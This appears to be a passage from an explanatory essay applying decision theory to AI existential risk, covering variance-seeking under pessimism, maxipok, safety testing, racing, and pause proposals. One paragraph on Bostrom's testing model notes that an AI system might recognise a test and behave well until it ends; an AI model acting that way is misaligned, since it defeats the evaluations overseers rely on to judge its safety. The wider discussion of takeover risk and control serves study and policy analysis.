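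Small changes to the rules can undo the result. If the goal is 100 and the casino limits each stake to 25, the gambler should still bet as much as he usefully can. But *Subfair red-and-black with a limit* shows that this isn't necessarily the best strategy if the limit is 30. Dubins also found that bold play can fail when the chance of winning depends on how much money the gambler has. These exceptions matter for any comparison with AI, because the theorem assumes a game with known rules and odds. It also assumes that losing everything is no worse than falling slightly short.

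### The argument in debates about AI

*Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work* is Richard Ngo's summary of his public discussion with Ben Pace about whether people worried about AI should work on government policy. Pace argues that small groups can now have enormous effects on the world, and that most projects achieve nothing while a few solve crucial problems. He concludes that talented people should put serious effort into high-variance strategies, and that policy is a poor place to look for them. Ngo replies that success often has less effect than it seems to. For example, he says, if Facebook had not become the leading social network, MySpace would have.

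A reader suggested that a threshold might explain the disagreement. Avoiding an existential catastrophe is like reaching a minimum score, so people who think humanity is on course to succeed should want less variance, and people who think it is on course to fail should want more. Perhaps Ngo was in the first group and Pace in the second.

Yudkowsky is far more pessimistic than most people in these debates. His 2022 essay "Death with Dignity" argued that humanity is very likely doomed because aligning AI is extremely hard and nobody has a plausible plan for doing it. He suggested that people aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity, which he defined as improving the logarithm of its odds of survival. He published the essay on April Fools' Day, but he had made most of its claims before.

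The AI safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish accepted the goal but disliked the slogan. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* takes its alternative from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where an "out" is a card that would let a losing player win. A player who is far behind should identify the cards that could still win the game and play as if one of them will come, instead of trying to limit the losses. Ladish thinks this is the same strategy as Yudkowsky's, but that many people will find it more motivating. He adds that in real life people may have to spend most of their time searching for outs, such as new alignment methods or policies that slow a race between developers.

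### Lower risk is better at every level

A commenter on Ngo's summary answered the threshold argument by pointing out that raising the chance of survival is good whatever the current level. Cutting the risk of extinction from 90% to 80% does as much good as cutting it from 20% to 10%. If survival and extinction are the only outcomes, the threshold rule therefore ranks policies the same way as the mean, and variance has no separate value.

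The same person also suggested how to repair the argument. The risk might get harder to reduce as it falls, so that going from 16% to 8% takes as much work as going from 32% to 16%, and an attempt to reduce it might backfire and double it. The current level of risk could then affect whether a risky attempt is worthwhile.

This idea works better with odds than with percentages, because a risk of 60% can't double. A 90% risk of catastrophe, for example, has odds of 9 to 1. Suppose an event, or shock, is equally likely to halve or double these odds. They become either 4.5 to 1 (a risk of 81.8%) or 18 to 1 (a risk of 94.7%). On average, the shock lowers the risk from 90% to 88.3%.

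| Starting risk | If the odds halve | If the odds double | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98.0% | 99.5% | 98.8% |
| 90% | 81.8% | 94.7% | 88.3% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 18.2% | 11.7% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 1.2% |

At a starting risk of 10%, the same shock raises the average risk to 11.7%. A pessimist and an optimist who both want the highest chance of survival can therefore disagree about the shock, even if they agree about its possible effects.

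### The S-shaped curve

We can see why by graphing the chance of survival, with each step to the right doubling the odds. The curve is S-shaped, rising slowly near 0%, fastest at 50%, and slowly again near 100%. On the lower half, a step to the right raises the chance by more than a step to the left lowers it. From a 10% chance, doubling the odds adds 8.2 percentage points and halving them subtracts 4.7. From a 90% chance, doubling the odds adds 4.7 points and halving them subtracts 8.2.

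The bell-curve example works for a similar reason. Suppose humanity survives only if its safety work reaches some standard, but nobody knows exactly what that standard is. The chance of survival then rises gradually with the quality of the work, and its graph can again be S-shaped. The spread that helps is in how well prepared humanity will be, rather than in how good the future is.

Yudkowsky described this curve in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a 2017 dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. One character wants to raise a careless company's chance of building secure software from 0% to 10%. The other estimates the odds against success at 1,000,000 to 1 and says that a lot of tactful advice might improve them to 200,000 to 1. That makes success about five times as likely, but the chance still rounds to 0.0%. If the company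 had started with a 15% chance, the same fivefold improvement in the odds would have raised it to 47%.

Someone who feels that nothing can help might therefore find it easier to stay motivated by counting improvements in the odds. On this scale, each doubling of the odds of survival is worth one point, whatever the starting odds. The shock is equally likely to gain or lose one point, so a person who maximises log-odds would be indifferent to it at any starting risk, whether 90% or 10%. A pessimist who took Yudkowsky's measure literally would therefore have no reason to gamble.

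Log-odds are also a poor final goal. Suppose one plan gives a 0.5% chance of survival, and another is equally likely to give 0.1% or 1%. The second plan has a higher overall chance of survival, 0.55%, but a lower average log-odds, equivalent to a chance of about 0.32%. A person who maximises average log-odds would choose the first plan, which is more likely to end in extinction. They might also avoid learning how likely survival is, since the news could lower their average log-odds.

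Yudkowsky answered this criticism by presenting log-odds as a short-term guide. Like the Kelly criterion, it depends on having many bets still to come. People who expect many more chances to improve the odds can aim for steady gains, while their long-term goal remains the highest probability of survival.

For someone aiming for a minimum outcome, the pessimist's case for gambling is reasonable only if the shock doesn't worsen the odds on average, the pessimism is right, and futures divide sharply into successes and failures.

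### Could the shock do more harm than good?

So far the shock has been equally likely to help or to harm, but a pessimist can accept one that is slightly more likely to harm. At a starting risk of 90%, the shock lowers the average risk if its chance of doubling the odds of catastrophe is below 63%. At a starting risk of 10%, that chance must be below 37%. The limit never exceeds two thirds, however close the starting risk is to 100%, so even an extreme pessimist should refuse a shock that is more than twice as likely to double the odds as to halve them.

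Pace's argument for high-variance projects relies on failures being mostly harmless. Some readers of Ngo's summary doubted this, because small groups of passionate people have often changed the world for the worse. One suggested that the First World War might not have happened, or might have taken a different form, without the Black Hand, the Serbian secret society linked to the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. Readers also mentioned revolutions and campaigns against genetically engineered crops. These examples show that a failed project can leave the world worse off than no project at all, though not that harm is more common than benefit.

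A reader of Ladish's essay made a similar point about AI. It is much easier to invent a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the alignment problem, so a call for bold action could do harm even if most of the plans it inspires are good. If 100 people each start a project with an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. Ladish agreed that the concern was legitimate, but thought that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to carry them out badly. He worried more that too few people were trying to come up with good plans.

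### What if the pessimist is wrong?

The shock helps at 90% and hurts at 10%, so a planner needs to know whether the risk is above or below 50%. If we start from 18.3%, the mean estimate in the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the shock raises the average risk to 20.5%.

Some people who take the danger seriously reject Yudkowsky's estimate and think humanity has a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover, even if safety research hardly grows and produces no great breakthrough. Early human-level systems might be fairly easy to align, for example, and could then help align later ones. On this view, ordinary improvements in security, monitoring and research noticeably raise the chance of survival, so there is less need to wait for a miracle.

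Even someone whose overall estimate of the risk is very high may have no reason to welcome the shock. Suppose a planner thinks there is an 85% chance that alignment is so hard that the risk is 99%, and a 15% chance that it is easier and the risk is 10%. The overall risk is about 86%, and applying the shock to this single figure lowers it by two percentage points.

But the shock happens in one world or the other. If alignment is hard, halving or doubling the odds lowers the average risk by 0.24 points. If alignment is easier, it raises the average risk by 1.72 points. Weighted by their probabilities, the two effects raise the overall risk by about 0.05 points. About 94% of the planner's chance of survival comes from the world where alignment is easier, which is where the shock raises the risk.

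A commenter on Ladish's essay noticed the same problem in card games. If one way you could still win is for the next few turns to go better than you fear, a desperate play may ruin the position that would have saved you. Likewise, people who think humanity is probably doomed should be careful not to damage the plans that would work if they are too pessimistic, if that possibility is their main source of hope.

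### Are futures all-or-nothing?

The threshold argument works only if every success is about equally good and every failure about equally bad. A football team 30 points behind may still take its best players off the field to protect them from injury, because there will be more games. Similarly, survival may not be the only thing that matters about a policy.

Bostrom's maxipok is a threshold rule for people who want to do the most good impartially. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. If only futures of value 0 count as catastrophes, Halt does best, with a 90% chance of an OK outcome. But if being stuck at value 40 counts as a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, Halt's chance falls to 10% and Tested does best, with 80%. Anyone applying maxipok therefore has to decide which disappointing futures count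 as OK.

*Beyond Existential Risk*, published by the research organisation Forethought, argues against the rule. The paper divides the benefit of an action into two parts:

benefit = (change in the chance of an OK outcome × original value of an OK outcome) + (new chance of an OK outcome × change in its value)

Maxipok considers only the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. In one of the paper's examples, terrorists with advanced biological weapons have a 1% chance of causing human extinction this century. A strong world government would remove this risk, but it would permanently reduce the value of the future by 5% because it would be more authoritarian and allow less cultural and moral diversity. If the future is otherwise worth 100, the government adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 point to the mean by preventing extinction and subtracts 5 points by making the future worse. Maxipok recommends the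 government even though the mean falls from 99 to 95.

The same formula helps explain the choice between Halt and Tested. Surviving futures average 42.2 points under Halt and 68.75 under Tested. Moving from Halt to Tested lowers the mean by 4.2 points because extinction is more likely and raises it by 21.2 points because the surviving futures are better, for a net gain of 17 points. A planner who follows maxipok and treats only extinction as a catastrophe counts only the 4.2-point loss.

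Maxipok would be a good guide if Dichotomy were true, meaning that futures clustered either near zero or near some high value. One possible reason to believe this is that goodness has a ceiling. However, *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that the ceiling would have to be low enough for most surviving civilisations to come close to it, but high enough that the present world is not already near it.

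Another possible reason is that the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than almost any other, so that only civilisations that found it would have much value. Almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, but people don't arrange matter at random. The paper notes that almost no arrangement of matter is a working car, yet General Motors makes cars reliably. It finds the evidence about the best uses of resources inconclusive. Even if they are vastly better, perhaps only some of the groups that divide up space would choose them.

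Uncertainty also weakens the case for Dichotomy. If we think futures might form two clusters but might also be spread along the whole scale, our overall distribution includes many middling futures. The two-cluster case could still dominate the average if its best futures were far better than those in the spread-out case. But according to the paper, this reasoning leads to trouble, because ever more extreme theories of value would dominate in turn.

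The paper considers a permanent change other than extinction at least as likely this century as extinction itself. This counters another argument for focusing on extinction, which is that all other changes, such as dictatorships and shifts in values, eventually fade. The paper argues that advanced AI could preserve a system of government indefinitely, because digital enforcers can copy themselves exactly and check the copies against stored originals. The first groups to settle other star systems might also keep them forever if defence is easier than attack over such distances.

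These arguments make a purely all-or-nothing view hard to accept, and they can weaken the case for the pessimist's gamble. At a starting risk of 90%, the shock raises the chance of survival from 10% to 11.7%. If the shock also lowers the value of survival by 15%, perhaps by weakening democratic institutions, the mean no longer rises. The gamble looks even worse if it could lead to a future worse than extinction, which a threshold rule counts as no worse than any other failure.

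### Why pessimism does not justify drastic acts

A low chance of survival doesn't make a plan more likely to work, even though it makes many plans seem to have little downside. A plan also has to be better than other uses of the same effort. At a starting risk of 90%, a reliable measure that improved the odds of survival by a fifth would do slightly more good than the shock, without the danger of doubling the odds of catastrophe.

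Yudkowsky warned against acting as if an unlikely scheme will work just because humanity is doomed otherwise. People who reason this way rarely stop at one convenient assumption. If a plan relies on three independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only 0.8%. If any of them is false, the plan may waste money and people that could have helped in the actual situation. He expects any success to depend on an unexpected piece of good news and on people who have stayed realistic enough to use it.

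He rejected deception for the same reason. Lying to the public about the danger might win supporters for a while, but if a real opportunity appeared later, nobody would have much reason to believe those who had lied. Anyone applying the threshold argument will overlook this loss of trust if they consider only the immediate effect on the chance of survival.

Ladish also denied that playing to outs gives anyone permission to carry out crazy or violent plans, most of which he thinks would fail. His critics wanted a stronger warning. A Magic player knows which cards are in the deck, but nobody has a list of the ways humanity might survive AI. Someone who feels certain that only one plan can work may destroy better ones without noticing. People following separate plans could also get in one another's way. The risk is smaller when people can reverse an action, but drastic acts are often hard to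 undo.

Ngo distinguishes between goals and methods. A start-up with a very unusual idea will usually do best by raising money and running the business in ordinary ways, and he thinks the same is true of reducing existential risk. MIRI, one of the most pessimistic organisations in the field, later moved in this direction. It said it would probably prioritise policy work and public communication over research, and that candour would usually be its best approach.

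## How do these criteria apply to racing, slowing or pausing AI development?

The case for starting a risky AI project depends heavily on whether anyone can stop it if it goes badly. Suppose a project is equally likely to add 60 points to the value of the future or subtract 60. If nobody can undo the result, its mean is 0, and a safe project that adds 10 points is better. But if a trial that uses up 5 points reveals the result, the planner can cancel a project that fails. The planner then has a half chance of gaining 60 points and otherwise gains nothing from the project, so its mean, after subtracting the 5 points for the trial, is 0.5 × 60 − 5 = 25 points.

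Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of having the chance to learn more before committing, and it grows with the spread of the outcomes. If the project could add or subtract 120 points, it would still be worth 0 without a trial but 55 with one, because the planner would keep the larger gain and avoid the larger loss by cancelling.

The trial has to catch at least half of the failures, or the safe project is better again. If a failure would lose 600 points instead of 60, the trial has to catch at least 19 in 20.

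A good trial would change the ranking of the four example policies. Suppose developers ran a trial of the systems built under Fast that caught 80% of those that would cause extinction. If cancelling a system left the world at value 40, Fast would have a mean of 69.4, well above Tested's 55, and a 9% risk of extinction, slightly below Halt's. This assumes that a dangerous system does no harm during the trial and that people can still switch it off afterwards, which is hardest to guarantee for the most capable systems.

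### What safety tests would add

Bostrom models developers who don't know how dangerous their system is. When they first have a system capable of superintelligence, its chance of causing a catastrophe is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and they consider all seven equally likely. Each time safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk, the developers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. They use the result to update their beliefs, then either launch the system or keep working.

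The average risk is 50% at the start and 40% by the first test. Bayes' rule gives the developers' new estimate after each result.

| Test results so far | Estimated risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One pass | 24% |
| One failure | 64% |
| Two passes | 13% |
| Two failures | 56% |

A single test gives useful information, but developers who launch after two passes still accept a risk of about one in eight. Bostrom notes that the tests can separate terrible systems from ones that are not obviously terrible, but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

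Bostrom compares this planner with one who has the same initial beliefs but no tests, and who must therefore choose a fixed pause in advance. Testing always raises expected utility, sometimes by allowing an earlier launch and sometimes by lowering the risk at launch. The improvement is small in percentage terms, which he attributes partly to the assumption that tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. In most cases the best plan still includes a short delay, which is longer when the system was initially very dangerous.

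The model may make repeated tests look more informative than they would be. It treats each result as a separate draw, so a system with an 80% risk is unlikely to pass several times in a row. But a real system might pass every time if it could recognise a test and behave well until it ended. Tests also have no value if a company would launch even after a failure, and Bostrom stresses that decision-makers must be willing and able to act on the results.

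### Adopting AI slowly when the damage may be permanent

Developers can also learn by releasing a technology gradually. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster, after which some of the sectors using it can't switch back. The longer people go without a disaster, the less likely they think one is.

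A sector should switch when its extra output this year exceeds the expected loss. The expected loss is the chance of a disaster this year, times the chance that the sector gets stuck, times the total cost of being stuck. Sectors where the technology could do little damage should therefore switch first.

The paper's numerical example assumes a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen and, if one is coming, an average wait of 20 years. In a disaster, half the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it, with annual damage of one to five times what they produce. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The table applies the paper's formula to two growth rates for the new technology, compared with 2% for the old one.

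| Sectors that should have switched | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| The first | After 18 years | After 9 years |
| Half | After 35 years | After 48 years |
| All | After 43 years | After 59 years |

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a more productive technology should spread more slowly after the first few decades. They assume that a more capable technology also does more damage in a disaster, so faster growth makes it worse to be stuck with the technology. Faster growth also puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a short delay matters less. The result reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output.

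The 59-year figure depends on a growth rate of 3.8%, just below the planner's 4% discount rate. As the two rates get closer, the best level of adoption falls towards zero. The planner also learns at the same speed no matter how few sectors use the technology, so there is no reason to adopt early to learn.

Other economists think that using AI can teach us about its dangers. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, report that in a model by Gans (2024), this learning justifies faster adoption as long as people can reverse it. They also quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who accepts that the risks are real but thinks companies have to release products to learn how to deal with them. This seems a good argument for releasing systems that people can withdraw after a failure, but it is much weaker for a system whose first serious failure could cause extinction.

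Adopting AI one sector at a time also offers little protection against a system that could end the world from a single laboratory. That danger depends more on how many laboratories there are and how careful each one is than on how many businesses use their products.

### Does the best developer or the worst one decide the outcome?

Suppose five developers work independently, and the quality of each one's safety work follows a bell curve with a mean of 50. On average, the best of the five results is about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the worst is equally far below it.

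| Standard deviation of each effort | Average effort | Expected best of five | Expected worst of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 61.6 | 38.4 |
| 20 | 50 | 73.3 | 26.7 |

More spread in results is an advantage if everyone can copy the best one. This could be true of alignment research, because one successful method might make every company's systems safe. But it is a disadvantage if the least careful developer can cause a catastrophe alone, even though no developer's average has changed.

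AI development probably involves both. Suppose each developer has a 10% chance of discovering a method that makes AI safe for everyone, a 10% chance of causing extinction, and an 80% chance of doing neither. With one developer, the chances of rescue and extinction are equal. With five, there is a 41% chance that at least one causes extinction, but only a 26% chance that someone makes the discovery and nobody causes extinction. In this example, extra developers raise the chance of extinction more than the chance of rescue because a discovery can't help anyone after an extinction.

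These figures assume that the developers succeed or fail independently. In practice they use similar methods and hardware, so they are likely to make similar mistakes. If shared causes account for three quarters of the variance in the quality of their work, the best and worst of five developers are on average only 0.58 standard deviations from the mean instead of 1.16.

### One project or many?

A single international project would have fewer chances to cause a catastrophe and no rival to race against. It would also give up the chance that a competitor finds a better method, and it would concentrate a lot of power in one organisation. In the previous example, a single project has a lower extinction risk than five separate developers combined if its risk is below 41%, so it could be much less careful than each of them and still be safer overall.

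Even people who think humanity should gamble because it is losing have a reason to want coordination. If a desperate plan has a 90% chance of losing control of AI and a 10% chance of giving people the tools to prevent any later disaster, one attempt leaves a 10% chance of survival. But if five companies each try their own version and a single loss of control is fatal, humanity survives only if all five succeed, a 1 in 100,000 chance. So a pessimist who would accept one such gamble should still want to stop the other four.

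How much caution varies between companies also depends on who controls them. A powerful founder can make unusual decisions, while a board or committee tends to average out its members' views. If individual leaders' caution varies with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of five independent leaders has a standard deviation of only about 9. Across five companies, the least cautious individual would be about 23 points below the mean, and the least cautious committee about 10 points below.

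People who favour individual control argue that if the normal course of events leads to disaster, only someone willing to depart from it can help. For example, a founder could halt a dangerous project against the wishes of investors when a committee might not. Their opponents reply that one company has more opportunity to harm than to help, because it can push the whole industry forward by releasing a more capable system but can't make the industry stop by pausing alone.

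I think this favours committees, at least while several companies are closely matched, because one reckless founder can then do much more harm than one cautious founder can do good. The case depends on committee members having different opinions and real power. A board whose members all share the founder's views would barely reduce the spread.

### Why do developers take more risk than the world should?

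A company keeps much of the profit from a successful AI system but bears only a small part of the harm if the system fails. If a project has a 60% chance of adding 100 points of value to the world and a 40% chance of destroying 200, its mean for the world is −20, so the world should reject it. But if the company keeps a fifth of any gain and bears a hundredth of any loss, the project's mean for the company is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 2 = 11.2, so the company will go ahead.

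The company also benefits from a wider spread of outcomes, even when the world does not. Raising the possible gain to 200 and the possible loss to 350 leaves the world's mean at −20 but doubles the company's mean to 22.6. The company can prefer the wider gamble without liking risk, because other people bear most of the loss.

In one version of Acemoglu and Lensman's example, firms in the most dangerous sector cause damage equal to five times their output but bear damage equal to only about 2.2 times their output. By the same formula as before, all sectors would then switch after about 31 years at the lower growth rate and 40 years at the higher one, instead of 43 and 59. Sectors may also switch in the wrong order. AI that spreads false information on social media might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms' owners, who would therefore adopt it early.

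A tax equal to the harm that firms ignore would correct this, but the tax may have to differ from sector to sector, and a government may not know enough to set it. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that the government could instead ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough, and let the other sectors choose whether to use it.

Guerreiro and colleagues study a single developer who can test a system on a limited group of users before deciding whether to release it to everyone. In their model, a planner counts the harm to the whole population, while the developer counts only its own share. If there are 1,000 households and the developer suffers as much as one of them, it will release systems with up to 1,001 times the expected harm the planner would allow, even if both agree about the risk.

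They also allow for the possibility that developers are more optimistic than everyone else. In that case, making a company pay for any damage its system causes isn't enough, because an optimistic company doesn't expect to pay much. Taxing the expected damage in advance would require the government to know what the company believes, and companies would have a reason to lie about it.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose that a regulator decide whether each system needs a limited test, and then use the results to decide whether the company may release it widely. Financial regulators already do something similar. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms test products on limited numbers of customers in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted the approach. Guerreiro and colleagues also point to Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 as a restricted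 release of the Claude Mythos model to learn about its risks.

This solution works only if a limited release can be reversed. If the first release is permanent, neither the test nor the later decision has any value in the model. A regulator also needs a way to measure the danger while the system has few users, but some dangers might appear only when millions of people use a system or when it controls important infrastructure.

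Extinction, unlike most other harms, would also kill the people who run AI companies. But their deaths would be a tiny share of the total loss, and some of them may hope that superintelligence will save them from ageing. An older executive could therefore accept a risk that would be unreasonable for humanity, even if they had no interest in profit.

### How a race makes this worse

Competition can lead developers to take risks that they would all prefer to avoid. Suppose two developers are racing to build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 5% if the winner was careful and 20% if it hurried. If both are careful or both hurry, each is equally likely to win. If only one hurries, it wins 90% of the time. The winner gets 100 points and the loser gets 50 if humanity survives, and both get 0 if it goes extinct. The table shows one developer's average score.

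| | The rival is careful | The rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 71 | 46 |
| Hurry | 77 | 60 |

Each developer does better by hurrying, whatever the other does. Both therefore hurry, and each scores 60, although each would have scored 71 if both had been careful. Their hurrying raises the risk of extinction from 5% to 20%, even though both would lose everything in extinction and neither likes risk for its own sake.

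A developer's incentive to race depends heavily on how much more the winner gets than the loser. If the loser gets 80 points instead of 50, a developer with a careful rival scores about 86 by being careful and 80 by hurrying, so it has no reason to start a race. But if it expects the rival to hurry, it still does better by hurrying. An agreement to share the benefits of AI could therefore make caution possible, but each side would also need good evidence that the other was keeping to it.

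The same reasoning applies to countries. A government that fears military defeat may consider second place much worse than 50 points, and may find a rival country's laboratories much harder to inspect than a company's. Guerreiro and colleagues mention work by Lian and Schaab on how competition between countries affects each government's incentive to regulate AI.

### Four positions on the speed of AI

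Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban advanced AI indefinitely. Bostrom favours moving quickly to a capable system and then pausing briefly before deploying it widely. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slowing development enough to gain an extra year or two. The US administration favours continuing to develop AI quickly. The table shows which outcomes each position makes more likely and which beliefs would support it.

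| Position | Outcomes it makes more likely | Beliefs that favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinite ban | Survival without the benefits of advanced AI | Superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, and countries can enforce a ban |
| Short pause near deployment | Large benefits within years, with a moderate remaining risk | Safety work goes fastest on a finished system, and the pause will end on time |
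| An extra year or two | Similar benefits slightly later, with a lower risk | Extra time reduces the risk quickly, and rivals also slow down |
| Continued speed | Early benefits or early extinction | The risk is low, delay hardly reduces it, or a less careful rival would take the lead |

### An indefinite ban

As Bostrom describes it, the ban would cover advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms. Of the four example policies, Halt is the closest to this ban, and its mean is 38. That is higher than the mean of a policy that leads only to extinction or a future of value 100, if that policy's extinction risk is above 62%. Yudkowsky and Soares think the risk is far higher than this. If they are right, even a ban with serious drawbacks would be better than continuing. At a risk of 20%, the ban would lower the mean by 42 points.

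The comparison also depends on whether the ban is permanent. Bostrom says that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with help from people genetically engineered for exceptional intelligence. Suppose Halt's most likely future has a 50% chance of leading to a later, safer attempt, which itself has a 90% chance of reaching value 100 and a 10% chance of extinction. Halt's mean then rises from 38 to 58, slightly above Tested's 55, but its total extinction risk also rises, from 10% to 14%.

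Bostrom worries that nobody would ever lift the ban. Whenever the time came to launch, people might decide to wait a little longer. At any given time, the people in charge might be healthy enough to prefer waiting several more decades. A strict worldwide ban would leave nowhere for development to continue, and the system that enforced it could become totalitarian. If enforcement were weak, development might continue in secret or in the countries least willing to cooperate.

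### A short pause near deployment

Bostrom distinguishes pauses by who imposes them. He most favours a leading company using its lead to take extra precautions, because this requires no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But the current leaders are only months apart, so such a pause would be short. A government could impose a longer pause, but it might last too long or move the work into the military. An international agreement could prevent one country from getting ahead while another pauses, but only if inspectors could check that the largest computing centres were idle.

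Even a short pause could backfire. If it came too early and nothing happened, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced much more suddenly once it ended. A pause would also give people more time to misuse existing systems.

Suppose a successful pause would lower the risk of extinction from 30% to 20%, but one that drove the work into secret military projects would raise it to 45%. A pause would then reduce the average risk only if its chance of backfiring were below 40%. Bostrom's advice to move quickly first and pause later is also difficult to carry out, because a company can speed up alone but may need its rivals' agreement to pause. The world could therefore get the faster development without the pause that was supposed to make it safe.

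### An extra year or two

The value of Amodei's proposal depends mainly on how quickly the risk falls. In the earlier example of a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year, waiting two years lowers the risk to 40.5%. The chance of success rises from 50% to 59.5%, a relative gain of 19%. Bostrom's model assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, so about 5% would die during the delay. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the relative gain is 2%, so in his model the delay is worse for existing people on average.

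The starting risk also matters. If it is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting two years raises the chance of success by almost 5%, which roughly balances the deaths in the model. But the actual death rate is only about 0.75% a year, so about 1.5% of people would die in two years, and even the 2% gain would slightly outweigh that. People who count future generations have another reason to wait.

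Two years is also longer than the lead Bostrom attributes to any company. A developer that slowed down alone for that long would probably fall behind, so most of the benefit depends on whether other companies and countries slow down too.

### Continued speed

The strongest reason to continue at full speed is that slowing down might let a less careful rival win. Suppose a country at full speed has a 20% risk of causing extinction. If it slows down and still leads, the risk falls to 12%, but if a rival overtakes it, the risk rises to 30%. Slowing down then reduces the average risk if the chance of being overtaken is below about 44%. A large lead is therefore a reason to slow down, because the leader can use some of it for safety and still stay ahead.

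This calculation treats every future in which humanity survives as equally good. A government that thinks a rival's victory would lead to permanent dictatorship might accept a higher risk of extinction to prevent it. The rival may believe the same about that government, in which case both have a reason to speed up.

Fast progress also brings medical and economic benefits sooner, which matters most to people who are old or ill. But this is a reason to go faster only if the added risk is small. If slowing down by a year would lower the risk of extinction by five percentage points, not slowing down would cause about 400 million more expected deaths in a population of eight billion. About 60 million people die each year from all causes.

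### One researcher's estimates

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, compares five levels of effort, Plans A to E, which differ in how much political support there is for safety and how much time that support provides.

| Plan | Main conditions | Estimated risk of AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work | 7% |
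| B | The US government secures one to three years | Between A and E |
| C | A leading company uses a lead of two to nine months | Between A and E |
| D | A small team inside a company has limited computing power for safety | Between A and E |
| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort | 75% |

Amodei's extra year or two would be about as long as Plan B's delay, while a slowdown by one company alone would be closer to Plan C.

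If we give AI takeover a value of 0 and every other future a value of 100, Plan A has a mean of 93 and Plan E has a mean of 25. Plan A also has the higher median and the lower variance, so someone who accepts these figures hardly needs to choose between the criteria. A ten-year delay wouldn't reverse the ranking even for someone who counts only people now alive. At the death rate in Bostrom's model, which is more than three times the actual rate, about 22% of them would die during the delay. The average person alive now would have a 72% chance of living to see a good outcome under Plan A, compared with 25% under Plan E.

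The estimates are one author's judgement, and other researchers could reasonably give very different ones. Some of the 68-point difference may also come from factors other than political cooperation, because a world that could agree on Plan A would probably be more careful about AI in other ways.

Although Plan A has the lowest risk, Greenblatt recommends putting most effort into Plans C and D. People deciding how to spend their time need to consider how likely they are to make a plan happen as well as how safe it would be. Suppose a campaign has a 0.1% chance of moving the world from a 75% risk to a 7% risk, while work inside an AI company has a 2% chance of lowering the risk from 50% to 40%. The campaign reduces the average risk by about 0.07 percentage points, while the less ambitious work inside the company reduces it by 0.2, almost three times as much.
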